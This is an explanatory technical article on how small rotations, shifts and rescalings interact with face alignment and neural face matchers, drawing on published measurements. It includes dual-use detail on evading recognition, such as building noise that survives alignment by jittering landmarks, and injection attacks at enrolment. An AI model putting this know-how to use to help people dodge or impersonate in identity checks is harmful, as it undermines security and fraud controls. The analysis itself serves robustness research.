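# Small geometric transformations as adversarial attacks on face matching: rotation, translation and scale changes

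## How a face matcher works and where geometry enters

A face matcher takes two photographs of faces and decides whether they show the same person. Phones use face matchers to unlock the screen and approve payments, border control relies on them, and licensing offices use them to catch people who apply for a second driving licence or passport under another name (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025, *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense strategies*). A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the matcher compares only these two lists.

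An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input that makes a face matcher give a wrong answer while a person notices little or nothing. The familiar kind adds faint noise to the pixels. Geometric attacks instead rotate, shift or rescale the whole photograph slightly, or slightly move single features such as the eyes and mouth. Whether a given movement has any effect depends heavily on how the photograph is processed before the matcher makes its decision, because one processing step is meant to cancel such movement.

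### From photograph to aligned crop

*Searching for Alignment in Face Recognition* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2021) divides the standard system into four steps: locate the face and a few points on it, align the picture to a template, compute a representation, and compare it with other representations.

A detector locates the face. RetinaFace (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2019), a widely used detector, outputs for each candidate region a score for how likely it is to be a face, a box around it, and five landmarks: the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. It learned to place these landmarks from about 84,600 training faces that its developers had marked by hand.

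Alignment comes next. The system rotates, rescales and shifts the photograph so that the landmarks fall as nearly as possible on fixed template positions, then cuts out a square, typically 112×112 pixels. A point at (u, v), with u counted to the right and v downward, goes to

u′ = s (u cos θ − v sin θ) + a
v′ = s (u sin θ + v cos θ) + b

where θ is the angle of rotation (clockwise on the screen when positive), s the rescaling factor, and a and b the shift. As written, the formula turns the picture about the point (0, 0). To turn it about some other centre, subtract the centre's coordinates first and add them back afterwards.

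This transformation has four parameters, but the five landmarks have ten coordinates, so on a real face it cannot match them all to the template exactly. The system therefore chooses the parameters that minimize the sum of squared distances between the transformed landmarks and the template. The usual template places the eyes near (38, 52) and (74, 52), the nose tip near (56, 72) and the mouth corners near (42, 92) and (71, 92). The remaining misfit reflects the face's own proportions, so wide-set eyes are still wide-set in the crop.

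Rotating the crop by 1° (0.0175 radians) about its centre moves each point by 0.0175 times its distance from the centre. An eye, about 18 pixels from the centre, moves about 0.3 pixels, and a corner of the crop, 79 pixels out, moves about 1.4. Rescaling by 2% also moves distant points more, by about 0.4 pixels at the eye and 1.6 at the corner, whereas a shift moves every point equally.

A picture has values only at whole pixels, so moving it by a third of a pixel means estimating values in between. For each pixel of the new picture, the software computes which point of the old picture should land there. If that point falls between four pixels, the software blends their values, giving the nearer ones more weight, a method called bilinear interpolation. Suppose the four grey values are 100 at top left, 140 at top right, 60 at bottom left and 80 at bottom right, on a scale from 0 for black to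 255 for white, and the point lies 0.3 of a pixel to the right of the left pair and 0.2 below the top pair. Blending along the top gives 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 112, and along the bottom 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 66. Blending these two gives 0.8 × 112 + 0.2 × 66 = 102.8.

If the point moves another 0.1 pixels to the right, the result becomes 106.4. The value changes smoothly with position. Attackers who have the network use this to calculate how its output responds to a tiny movement of the picture, much as they can for a tiny change in brightness.

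### Embedding, score and threshold

The aligned crop now goes into the network. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) presented a training method that is typical of later ones. A convolutional network takes the 112×112 crop and computes 512 numbers, called the embedding. During training, the network classifies photographs by person (one training set held 5.8 million images of 85,000 people), and each person has a direction in the 512-dimensional space. Training reduces the angle between a photograph's embedding and the direction for the person shown. The method adds 0.5 radians, about 29°, to that angle before scoring it, so one person's embeddings must cluster much more tightly than correct classification alone would require. After training, the developers discard the classifying layer and keep the part that computes embeddings, which also works on people who were not in the training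 set.

To compare two photographs, the matcher takes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings x and y:

match score = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system counts the pair as a match.

Operators set the threshold by the errors they will tolerate. The false-accept rate is the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly declares a match at a given threshold. To calibrate the threshold, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, scored all 124,750 possible pairs of 500 unaltered photographs and chose the value that only 1% of the pairs exceeded. On aligned crops, the threshold was 0.179 for a network called IR152 and 0.467 for one called FaceNet. A score of 0.3 is therefore a match on IR152 but a rejection on FaceNet, so a cosine score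 reported in a paper means little without the network and threshold.

The threshold also depends on how the photograph is prepared before it enters the network. When Parlayıcı and colleagues skipped alignment and resized the whole photograph to fit the input, the 1% threshold for a third network, MobileFace, rose from 0.288 to 0.402. They attribute this to the background and framing that whole photographs of different people share, which make the embeddings more alike. The choice of template also matters. Xu and colleagues trained four models on four templates that kept different amounts of hair, chin and background, and the models gave the same pairs of faces markedly different cosines.

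A false-accept rate of 1% would be far too high for many uses, but a stricter threshold rejects more genuine pairs. Deng and colleagues reported in 2019 that ArcFace, with RetinaFace as the face detector, accepted 89.59% of same-person comparisons on the hard benchmark IJB-C at a false-accept rate of one in a million. It therefore rejected about one genuine pair in ten without any attack.

### Verification, identification and closed-set classification

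Verification is the one-to-one task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Identification is the one-to-many task, in which the system compares a new photograph with everyone enrolled in a gallery and returns the best candidates, or nobody. An investigator can review a ranked list of candidates by eye. NIST, the US standards institute that tests these algorithms, considers a threshold appropriate for automated uses such as aircraft boarding and access control, because false matches must be rare and people seldom intervene.

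Closed-set classification looks similar but is an easier task. The network must choose one person from a fixed list, and everyone on the list appears in its training data. There is no threshold and no "none of these" option. *Fast Geometrically-Perturbed Adversarial Faces* (Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, 2018), one of the main works on moving facial features, attacked a classifier of this kind, and other researchers also tested their attacks only in this setting.

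An attack that fools a closed-set classifier may not fool a verifier. If an altered photograph scores 0.50 against the person it shows and 0.52 against somebody else on the list, the classifier gives the wrong name and the attack counts as a success, but a verifier with a threshold of 0.27 still matches the photograph to the right person. If the photograph instead scores 0.20 against the right person and lower against everyone else, the classifier gives the right name but the verifier rejects the match. Deng and colleagues made a related point about training, noting that an ordinary classification loss yields features that can separate a closed set of people but are not discriminative enough to recognise new ones. A success rate against a closed-set classifier is evidence that movement affects the network's features, but it does not measure how often the attack would beat a real matcher.

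### Moving the picture and moving the face

A whole-image movement rotates, shifts or uniformly rescales the entire photograph, so it doesn't change the proportions of the face. *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder* (2026), a paper on how people perceive faces, allows only these movements in its preprocessing. They give every face the same position and size without changing the ratio of the distance between the eyes to the distance from eyes to mouth.

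Alignment is designed to undo such movements. If someone rotates a photograph by 5° before submitting it, the landmarks rotate with it, alignment removes the extra 5°, and the crop is almost unchanged apart from some blur from interpolation. This works only if the detector places the landmarks well, and Kim, Su and colleagues (2024) note in *KeyPoint Relative Position Encoding for Face Recognition* that it may fail to do so on low-quality images. A rotation applied to the crop itself, after alignment, reaches the network uncorrected.

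An experiment therefore has to state at which point the movement happened and whether there was any alignment. Often there was none. Parlayıcı and colleagues examined thirteen published methods for altering photographs so that face recognition fails on them, only one of which aligned the pictures when testing. They also found that a standard noise attack succeeded 54.8% of the time on whole photographs, but 24.4% of the time when the same files went through detection, alignment and cropping. That attack changes pixel values and moves nothing, so the result can't be used to estimate the success of geometric attacks, but it is a good reason to distrust any test that leaves out those steps.

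A feature movement shifts, rescales or rotates one part of the face relative to the others, which changes the face's proportions. Alignment can correct only part of this change, because no single rotation, rescaling and shift of the whole face can restore its original shape. For example, if a face's landmarks sit exactly on the usual template and one eye centre is moved by 2 pixels, the least-squares fit shifts, turns and rescales the whole crop slightly. This reduces that eye's displacement to about 1.1 pixels but pushes the other eye about 0.7 pixels out of place.

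Attackers describe either kind of movement with a displacement field, a list of how far and in which direction each landmark or pixel moves. The warp is the picture that results after interpolation fills in the pixel values.

Pixel noise, by contrast, changes pixel values in place. The attacker caps the change with a pixel distance, which compares two pictures pixel by pixel and is written as an ℓp norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single pixel, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes. A common cap, which Parlayıcı and colleagues also used, is 16/255, so each pixel value may rise or fall by at most 16 levels out of 255. Such a cap is a poor measure of movement. Where a dark pixel of value 40 borders a bright one of 200, the 0.3-pixel shift in the 1° example can change a value by 48, three times the cap.

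### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker can reach

Dodging means making a matcher fail to recognise a person, so the score between two photographs of that person has to drop below the threshold. Some authors, including Kilany and Mahfouz, call this obfuscation. Impersonation means making the matcher mistake a person for someone else, so the score between photographs of the two people has to rise above the threshold.

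The two goals are opposed, so a badly set threshold overstates success at one and understates success at the other. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that many papers since 2021 had copied the same four thresholds, and that on whole photographs these gave false match rates of 2.3% to 5.4%, not the 1% the papers assumed. When they reran two published impersonation methods with corrected thresholds, the success rate fell from 30.2% to 14.1% for AMT-GAN and from 31.6% to 14.7% for DiffAM.

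Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and gradients and can calculate which movement changes the score fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or builds the altered picture on a substitute model and hopes that it fools the real one. Researchers often test the substitute approach with four networks, building the attack on three and trying it on the fourth. White-box results are easier to get, and they indicate what is possible in principle more than what an outsider could do to a commercial system.

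An attack also depends on how the picture enters the system. Dabouei and colleagues separate "passive" recognition, where people submit a digital or printed photograph to register their identity, from "active" recognition, where a surveillance or access-control camera takes the picture. A person enrolling with a digital file can take as long as they like to prepare it, making changes as small as a fraction of a pixel. The operator also has unlimited time to examine the file, which makes enrollment the harder target in one respect. But an altered photograph that gets into the gallery may protect its owner from recognition for years.

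At a gate, the camera photographs whoever stands in front of it, so an attacker cannot edit the image beforehand, for example by moving one eye two pixels sideways. Attackers there have used heavy makeup and specially made accessories, both of which draw attention. A successful injection attack does give the attacker control over single pixels, because it feeds a prepared picture or video into the system in place of the camera's own. The technical specification *Biometric data injection attack detection* covers such attacks at both enrolment and verification. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the current revision of NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines introduces requirements for detecting them.

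## Rotating, shifting or rescaling the whole photograph

Alignment cancels any rotation, shift or uniform rescaling of the whole photograph, as long as the detector still marks the same five points on the face. Let T be the attacker's change and M the alignment that best fits the original photograph to the template. For the changed photograph, undoing T and then applying M is also a permitted alignment, because any sequence of rotations, uniform rescalings and shifts is equivalent to a single rotation, rescaling and shift. This alignment puts every landmark exactly where M put it before. No other alignment can fit better, because combining it with T would then beat M on the original photograph. The least-squares fit is therefore this alignment, and the face lands on the same spot in the crop. The argument doesn't cover stretching only the photograph's width, because no rotation, uniform rescaling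 or shift can undo a stretch.

Some blur remains because the attacker's software interpolates once to make the moved photograph, and the matcher interpolates again to make the crop. For example, a half-pixel shift spreads a bright line, one pixel wide and of value 200 on a background of 40, over two pixels of value 120. Shifting it back gives 80, 120 and 80, so the line has half its original contrast with the background. A half-pixel shift blurs the most, and it affects only the finest detail. In a photograph much larger than the crop, most of that detail would disappear anyway when the system shrinks the face to 112×112 pixels.

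Alignment also cannot restore a part of the face that a large shift has pushed out of the frame. *ARoFace for Low-Quality Face Recognition*, which presents a method for training matchers on slightly moved faces, states in its supplement that extreme shifts can remove essential parts of the face, whereas rotation removes nothing.

### One wrong landmark moves every pixel

All of this assumes that the landmarks are located perfectly. Any landmark error slightly rotates, rescales and shifts the crop, and the network receives the crop without correction.

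The size of the effect follows from the least-squares fit. Subtract from the detected landmarks their average position, and call the results (u, v). Do the same with the template positions, and call those (p, q). The best rotation and scale are then

s cos θ = Σ(up + vq) / Σ(u² + v²)
s sin θ = Σ(uq − vp) / Σ(u² + v²)

with each sum running over the five landmarks. The shift is whatever carries the average of the detected landmarks onto the average of the template.

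The ArcFace template, to two decimals, has the eyes at (38.29, 51.70) and (73.53, 51.50), the nose tip at (56.03, 71.74) and the mouth corners at (41.55, 92.37) and (70.73, 92.20). Suppose a face sits exactly on these points, but the detector marks the left-hand eye 2 pixels too low. The numerators are then 2661.6 and 35.5, and the denominator is 2624.4. This gives s cos θ = 1.0142 and s sin θ = 0.0135, which is a clockwise rotation of 0.76° and an enlargement of 1.4%. The average of the detected landmarks is also 0.4 pixels too low, so alignment moves the whole crop up by 0.4 pixels.

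When the detector marks one eye too low, the face appears to lean to that side and to be slightly too short, and alignment wrongly compensates for both. The wrongly marked eye ends up 0.9 pixels above its proper place, the other eye 0.7 pixels out of place, and the top left corner of the crop 2.2 pixels out. The opposite corner of the mouth hardly moves. If the detector marks the eye 2 pixels too close to the nose, the crop turns by 0.9° the other way and grows by 1.2%. If it marks all five landmarks 2 pixels too low, alignment shifts the crop by 2 pixels without turning or resizing it.

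Kim and colleagues compared RetinaFace's landmarks with hand-marked ones and found cases where one or two bad points greatly changed the scale and position of the aligned face. A 2-pixel error is also realistic. Parlayıcı and colleagues report that two common detectors, MTCNN and RetinaFace, disagreed by 3.24 pixels on 256-pixel-wide photographs. Their alignment shrinks a region of roughly 199 pixels to 112, so the disagreement is about 1.8 pixels in the crop.

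On clear photographs this seems to do little harm. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran the same unaltered pictures through their own alignment and through a recognition library's. The two embeddings of a picture had average cosines of 0.960, 0.973 and 0.978 on three networks, where thresholds for a 1% false-accept rate lay between 0.146 and 0.184. But a cosine of 0.96 is an angle of 16°, and turning one embedding by 16° can change its score against another photograph by as much as 0.28. The change is that large only if the embedding moves directly towards or away from the other one. An accidental error would have this effect only by chance, but an attacker would look for a movement that produces it.

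Landmark errors affect small faces much more. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for cameras up to 1,000 metres away. The eyes in their pictures can be only 15 pixels apart. The template puts them 35 pixels apart, so alignment magnifies such a face 2.3 times, and a 2-pixel landmark error in the photograph becomes 4.7 pixels in the crop.

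### How much misalignment a matcher tolerates

The most systematic measurements come from *Predicting Performance of a Face Recognition System Based on Image Quality* (2015), which tested five systems that predate current networks. It applied a grid of rotations and shifts to the hand-marked eye positions of the query photograph. Recognition degraded severely when facial features moved far from their usual positions or out of the crop. Beyond 10° of rotation, some shifts improved recognition because they moved the nose and mouth partly back into position. Misalignment also changed the match scores of same-person and different-person pairs in the same way, so a threshold set on well-aligned faces can be wrong for misaligned ones even if the two groups are still separable.

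Early deep networks were more robust. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Deep Learning Based Representation for Face Recognition* (2016) found that they tolerated random errors added to the eye positions of up to 10% of the distance between the eyes. In the ArcFace crop that would be 3.5 pixels, well above the 2-pixel example. But the task was easy, because the photographs were frontal and the networks had to identify people from a closed set of 120.

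In *Towards End-to-End Face Recognition through Alignment Learning*, Zhong, Chen and Huang (2017) trained several versions of one network that differed only in how they aligned faces. On LFW, a benchmark of 6,000 pairs of photographs, the version that only cropped the detected face reached 97.68% accuracy. A version that learned its own rotation, scale and shift reached 98.65%, and one trained on faces that others had aligned in advance reached 98.35%. Learned alignment raised accuracy over cropping by about one percentage point, or about 58 of the 6,000 pairs.

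Alignment errors can still do harm, despite that small gap. The version without alignment had also trained without it, and it received both photographs of each pair cropped in the same way. *Face Shape-Guided Deep Feature Alignment for Face Recognition Robust to Face Misalignment* (2022) instead gives each photograph a randomly chosen alignment. Accuracy was then lower than with no face detection, mainly because the two photographs in a pair no longer matched in framing. Much of the damage, then, comes from inconsistency between the two photographs, or between training and use. An attacker who submits one photograph of a pair can create such an inconsistency, provided that it survives alignment.

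### Tying attention to the landmarks

Kim and colleagues tried to make the network itself less dependent on alignment. Their method, KP-RPE, modifies a vision transformer, a network that cuts the crop into a grid of patches and lets each patch gather information from all the others. How much patch i takes from patch j depends on an attention score,

e = (Q · K + B) / √d

where Q and K are lists of d numbers that the network computes from patches i and j, and B is a correction for their positions. A higher score means that more information flows from j to i.

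In ordinary relative position encoding, the network looks up B in a learned table according to the offset between the two patches. The table is the same for every picture, so B does not change when the face is larger than usual, even though an offset that normally reaches from the eye to the nose now reaches only part of the way.

KP-RPE computes a new table for each picture from its landmarks. For each patch, it takes the horizontal and vertical distances to the five landmarks, ten numbers in all, and multiplies them by a learned matrix to get the values of B for that patch. The correction for a patch beside the nose can therefore stay much the same wherever the nose is in the picture. The network computes the tables only once per picture, so this adds little computation.

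To test this, they trained small transformers on aligned faces and evaluated them on both aligned and unaligned faces. For unaligned faces, the system only resized the detector's box to 112×112 pixels. The IJB-C columns show the share of same-person comparisons accepted at a false-accept rate of 0.01%, and the CFP-FP columns show the accuracy on pairs of frontal and profile photographs.

| Network | IJB-C, aligned | IJB-C, unaligned | CFP-FP, aligned | CFP-FP, unaligned |
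|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 92.22% | 21.62% | 96.11% | 72.81% |
| With an ordinary relative encoding | 92.72% | 34.73% | 97.01% | 77.91% |
| With KP-RPE | 94.20% | 91.85% | 96.60% | 93.56% |

The plain transformer lost 70.6 points on IJB-C, while the modified one lost 2.35. A variant that computed its table only from the landmarks' positions in the picture, without each patch's distance to them, accepted just 14.91% of unaligned comparisons, fewer than the plain transformer. Adding the distances raised this to 85.22%, and giving each part of the attention mechanism its own table raised it to 91.85%.

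These are ordinary alignment failures rather than attacks. A raw detector box can differ from the template in scale, position and tilt at once, by much more than the 0.76° and 1.4% of the worked example. The collapse mostly reflects the difference between the framing the network was trained on and the framing it was given, and it happened even though training included random rescalings, shifts and rotations of up to 20°. Zhong and colleagues' network, which was trained on unaligned faces, had no comparable drop in performance, although LFW accuracy is also a much less demanding measure than acceptance at a 0.01% false-accept rate.

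KP-RPE still needs a landmark detector, but a bad landmark distorts only the part of the correction that depends on it, while in alignment it moves the whole picture. When Kim and colleagues perturbed the landmarks, accuracy on CFP-FP fell by about 1.5% within the range they considered realistic. However, their formula multiplies every coordinate by the same factor, which moves all the landmarks together, so the test may be a poor guide to errors in a single landmark, such as a misplaced eye.

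With larger models and more training data, the method made almost no difference on aligned IJB-C faces (97.13% against 97.14%). On TinyFace, a benchmark of very small faces, the share of photographs for which the right person ranked first rose from 74.81% to 75.80%. Liu and colleagues used KP-RPE as the face component of their long-range system, which took part in NIST's 2025 evaluation of face recognition in video. *SapiensID* (2025) drops alignment altogether, on the grounds that face recognition models perform poorly when it fails.

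The effect of a single small movement on a current matcher is still hard to determine. The 2015 tests separated rotation from shift but used old systems and left out scale, while Kim and colleagues blended gradually from the raw box to the aligned crop, which changes everything at once. Neither study reports how much the match score drops when a crop turns by exactly 1° or grows by exactly 2% and nothing else changes. The survey *The Elements of End-to-end Deep Face Recognition* (2020) reports that the number of landmarks, the crop size and the vertical position of the face all greatly influence recognition, so any such figure would hold only for one alignment setup.

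### Pixel noise fails when the picture moves

Parlayıcı and colleagues did vary shift and rotation separately on four networks, but they were testing whether pixel noise that lets a person dodge recognition still works after the picture has moved slightly.

They used photographs that already contained noise from MI-FGSM, a standard attack that repeatedly adjusts pixel values in the direction that most lowers the match score, changing each by at most the usual 16 levels out of 255. The usual test in this field shrinks the whole photograph from 256 to 112 pixels by reading its values at a regular grid of positions. They shifted this grid by a quarter or half of an output pixel, or rotated it slightly, and left the scale and crop unchanged. Half an output pixel is about 1.14 pixels of the original photograph. The table shows how many of 200 photographs escaped recognition.

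| Network | No movement | Rotation of 1° | Rotation of 3° | Shift of ¼ pixel | Shift of ½ pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 66.0% | 34.5% | 27.5% | 28.0% | 10.5% |
| MobileFace | 57.5% | 21.5% | 17.0% | 22.5% | 5.5% |
| IRSE50 | 47.5% | 14.0% | 10.5% | 13.5% | 3.0% |
| FaceNet | 47.5% | 39.5% | 38.0% | 41.5% | 36.5% |

On IR152, the attack lost 55.5 points under the half-pixel shift. An earlier attack by the same team, which makes smoother noise concentrated on the face, lost at most 3.5 points on any network. Losses were smaller on FaceNet than on the other three networks because FaceNet takes a 160×160 input, so it samples the photograph on a different grid from the networks used to build the noise.

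These results show how fragile pixel noise is when a picture moves, but not that movement works as an attack. In every cell of the table, movement helped the matcher recognise the person again. The experiment could not have shown movement preventing a match, because the researchers passed the clean reference photograph through the same processing as the altered one. A photograph without noise would have matched itself perfectly however far the grid moved.

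The loss from the half-pixel shift depends on how fine the noise is. Drawing MI-FGSM's noise at 64×64 pixels and then enlarging it reduced the average loss from 30.0 points to 1.2. The coarser noise was also weaker before the shift, letting 42.9% of photographs escape instead of 59.3%. Fine noise depends on exactly where the software samples the picture, an effect called aliasing.

Full alignment also weakens fine noise, though less than the half-pixel shift does. In the runs where that shift reduced MI-FGSM's success by 30.0 points, alignment reduced it by 18.6. In another set of runs, where alignment reduced it by 30.9 points, Parlayıcı and colleagues added the steps of a realistic system one at a time and measured the effect of each. Restricting the noise to the area of the crop lowered the attack's success by 4.7 points, sampling the face at the new scale by 26.6, and rotation by 1.5.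 These figures depend on the order of the steps. The effect of rotation may also be small partly because the photographs came from FFHQ, where faces are already close to upright.

An attacker can recover most of this loss by including the alignment step in the attack. The researchers did this by calculating each pixel's effect on the aligned crop and jittering the landmarks by about 1.5 pixels at every step. MI-FGSM's success against aligned faces then rose from 24.4% to 74.6%. On three newer networks not used to build the noise, alignment had reduced its success from 40.9% to 1.9%, and the change raised it to 47.3%. Some noise survives alignment even without this change. The smoother attack succeeded 92.9% of the time on whole photographs and 86.0% on aligned ones, although its success on the three newer networks fell from 75.5% to 35.1%.

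Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, found that a change of face detector can also make pixel noise less effective. They built three kinds of pixel noise on 3,000 celebrity photographs, using seven detectors to crop the faces. The attacker knew the recognition network but not the matcher's detector. Nearly every attack succeeded when both used the same detector, but success fell to as little as 22% when the detectors differed. Noise built with MTCNN still worked almost every time on systems that used RetinaFace or YOLOv8, which crop faces in much the same way, so the crop seems to matter more than the detector itself. The interpolation method made little difference.

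They did not study alignment, which probably explains why the detector mattered so much. A system that only crops the detected box passes the detector's framing to the network, whereas five-point alignment maps every face to the same template. In Parlayıcı and colleagues' tests with alignment, MI-FGSM succeeded 24.4% of the time with MTCNN and 25.2% with RetinaFace.

### Noise that moves the crop

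Pixel noise also affects the detector. In Croft and colleagues' tests, the box around an altered face overlapped the original box by 93% or 94% (the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover). If the difference came entirely from a sideways shift, 93% would mean the box moved by about 3.6% of its width, or 4 pixels in a 112-pixel crop. This unplanned movement weakened the attacks. For LowKey, one of the three attacks, the average similarity between an altered photograph and its original rose from −0.58 to −0.30 when the system detected the face again.

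Parlayıcı and colleagues saw the opposite effect. Their noise moved the detected landmarks by 2.56 pixels, and the resulting misalignment raised their attacks' success by 1.8 to 4.4 points. They attribute the difference to how each team built its noise. Croft and colleagues tuned theirs to one crop, so any shift of that crop spoiled it. Parlayıcı and colleagues tuned theirs to the whole photograph, and a slightly misplaced crop mainly made the face harder to recognise.

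In those experiments, a small movement of the whole image got past alignment and helped someone dodge recognition, but only by a few points, and the accompanying noise accounted for most of the effect. The movement was a side effect of that noise, which neither team designed to push the landmarks in a chosen direction, so these figures do not measure how far a deliberate attack on the detector could turn, shift or rescale the crop.

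## Why a network's output changes when the picture moves slightly

If alignment doesn't fully correct a movement, the network receives a face slightly off the template. A convolutional network should tolerate this. Each convolutional layer slides small filters over the picture and records how well every position matches each filter. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, this map of responses also moves one pixel to the right, a property called shift equivariance. Averaging the map over all positions then gives a number that doesn't depend on where the responses are. A network built only from these steps would be shift-invariant, meaning that moving the picture would not change its output.

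Real networks also shrink their maps between layers, usually by keeping every second value in each direction. This subsampling saves computation, but Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, identified it as the reason the output can change when the picture moves slightly.

### Keeping every second value

Keeping the first, third and fifth values of the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 gives 0, 1, 0. If the row moves one step to the right, it becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, and the same positions give 0, 0, 1. The peak has moved one step on the coarser grid, which is two steps on the original. If the row moves one step to the left instead, the result is still 0, 1, 0.

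Both results add up to 1, so averaging would hide the difference. A narrower peak can vanish. Keeping only the values at odd positions turns 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 into 0, 1, 0, but if the peak moves one step to the right, the result is 0, 0, 0. A filter that responds only when an eye corner is exactly at its centre would therefore detect the corner at odd positions and miss it at even ones.

This is aliasing, the effect that weakened fine pixel noise under a half-pixel shift. It happens when a signal contains finer detail than the sampling grid can record. The standard remedy is to blur before subsampling. A simple blur replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. The narrow peak becomes 0, ¼, ½, ¼, 0, 0, and subsampling gives 0, ½, 0. The shifted peak gives 0, ¼, ¼. The two results still differ, but both add up to ½, so the average is the same.

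Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, added this blur to several well-known networks and retrained them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes. With the strongest blur, the ResNet50 network gave the same answer to two shifted copies of a photograph 2.1 percentage points more often, and its accuracy rose slightly.

The gain is small partly because networks apply a nonlinear step after each filter, typically setting every value below some level to zero. If that level is 0.3 in the example, the ½ in the first copy stays but both quarters in the second become zero, so the averages differ again. Azulay and Weiss give a similar example with a wider blur. They also trained a network with no subsampling on very small pictures and found it perfectly shift-invariant, but this takes too much computation to be practical for larger pictures.

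Each subsampling step doubles the distance a picture must move before the grids line up again. The ArcFace network shrinks its maps four times, from 112 positions across to 7, so the grids line up exactly only when the picture shifts by a multiple of 16 pixels. Alignment errors are usually much smaller, from a fraction of a pixel to two pixels.

### One-pixel shifts in object classifiers

In 2018, Azulay and Weiss tested six networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When they shrank a photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the network's top answer changed up to 30% of the time, even though they did not search for a harmful movement. With crops like those used in training, the rate for three common networks was between 5% and 14%.

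They attributed the gap to the networks' training data. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it, so a network can learn to ignore small shifts in such pictures without learning to ignore shifts in general. The rate of changed answers approached zero for photographs that closely resembled the training set and 30% for the least typical ones.

Larger training sets have not removed the problem. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, two vision transformers trained on very large collections of pictures. They looked at the embedding as well as the class label. For each photograph, they found the most similar of 1,300 others from the same class, then moved the photograph by one pixel and searched again. At least one of the possible one-pixel shifts changed which picture was most similar for 38% of photographs with DINOv2 and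 43% with OpenCLIP.

That figure is for the worst shift. A random one-pixel shift changed the nearest neighbour 15% of the time with DINOv2 and 18% with OpenCLIP. DINOv2's class label changed much less often, for 6.5% of photographs under the worst shift and 2.4% under a random one. The neighbour test is demanding because the 1,300 candidates all show the same kind of object. When two of them are almost equally similar to the photograph, a tiny change in its embedding can swap their order.

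Their remedy, Robust Inference by Crop Selection, needs no retraining. It scores every possible 140×140 crop of a 224×224 picture with a fixed formula and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network. The formula need not find the object. It only has to give the same pixels the same score, so that after a shift the same crop wins again, unless it has left the frame or a new crop at the edge scores higher. If the winner is equally likely to be anywhere in a picture n pixels wide, the chance that no shift of up to Δ pixels changes the result is at least

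((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

where k is the width of the crop. For a one-pixel shift this is (83/87)², or 91%, but for nine pixels it is only 42%. In practice, the share of photographs that kept their nearest neighbour under every one-pixel shift rose from 62% to about 95% with DINOv2. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to about 82.5%, because the chosen crop covers only 39% of the picture. The method handles only shifts by whole pixels.

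Face alignment also chooses the crop based on the picture's content. But it uses landmarks from another neural network, whose output may itself change when the picture shifts slightly, whereas the fixed formula always gives identical pixels the same score.

### Patches and position codes

A vision transformer subsamples heavily in its first step, when it cuts the picture into patches. If the patches are 16 pixels wide, a one-pixel shift pushes a column of pixels out of each patch and brings in another. A 16-pixel shift preserves the contents of the patches but moves them to different places on the grid. Many transformers add a position code, a list of numbers that depends on the patch's place, to each patch, so the network's input still changes. Codes based on the offset between two patches avoid this, but only for shifts by whole patches. KP-RPE, described above, ties the code to the landmarks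 instead. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (2023) also lists self-attention and the merging of patches among the parts that need redesigning.

Michaeli and Soudry (2025) rebuilt a transformer called XCiT to remove these effects in *Alias-Free ViT*. They blurred before each subsampling step, carried out the nonlinear steps at a finer resolution and left out the position codes. In the smaller of two models, the share of ImageNet pictures that kept the same predicted label after a random half-pixel shift rose from 82.0% to 98.7%, and accuracy did not fall. Another method, which chooses the sampling grid according to the picture's content, kept the label for 100% of pictures after whole-pixel shifts but 87.5% after half-pixel shifts. The half-pixel figure is more relevant to faces, because a crop that alignment has turned or rescaled rarely moves by whole pixels.

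These tests used cyclic shifts, which no camera produces, in which pixels that leave one side of the picture reappear on the other. Shifman and Weiss tested shifts in which new pixels enter at the edge. An earlier anti-aliased network, built to withstand cyclic shifts, still changed its nearest neighbour for about one photograph in ten in their test.

The patch grid still has a measurable effect on recent models. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, ran DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 with the grid in four positions and averaged the results. On a benchmark for labeling the object type at every pixel, averaging raised the score by 1.4 points for DINOv2 and 0.8 for DINOv3. A similar test on street scenes took about four times as long as a single run.

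### Borders and the final layers

Near the edge of a picture, a filter reaches beyond the last pixel, and most networks fill the missing area with zeros. The filter's response there depends on its distance from the edge, which gives the network information about absolute position. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) showed that one convolutional layer, followed by a step that keeps only the largest response, could perfectly classify where a patch lay in a picture. In deeper networks, this border effect can reach far into the picture. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) found that filling with zeros gives a network more position information than filling with mirrored or repeated pixels.

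The last layers can also depend on position, because a fully connected layer gives each position in the final map its own weight instead of averaging over positions. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) consider this the main cause of shift sensitivity in VGG-16, an older object classifier. They averaged the maps at several depths and sent the averages directly to the classifier. For shifts of up to 50 pixels, the average loss of accuracy relative to a centred picture fell from 9 points to 5. In a separate test on handwritten digits, accuracy still rose and fell regularly with the size of the shift, recovering whenever the shift was a multiple of the pooling window, as expected from aliasing.

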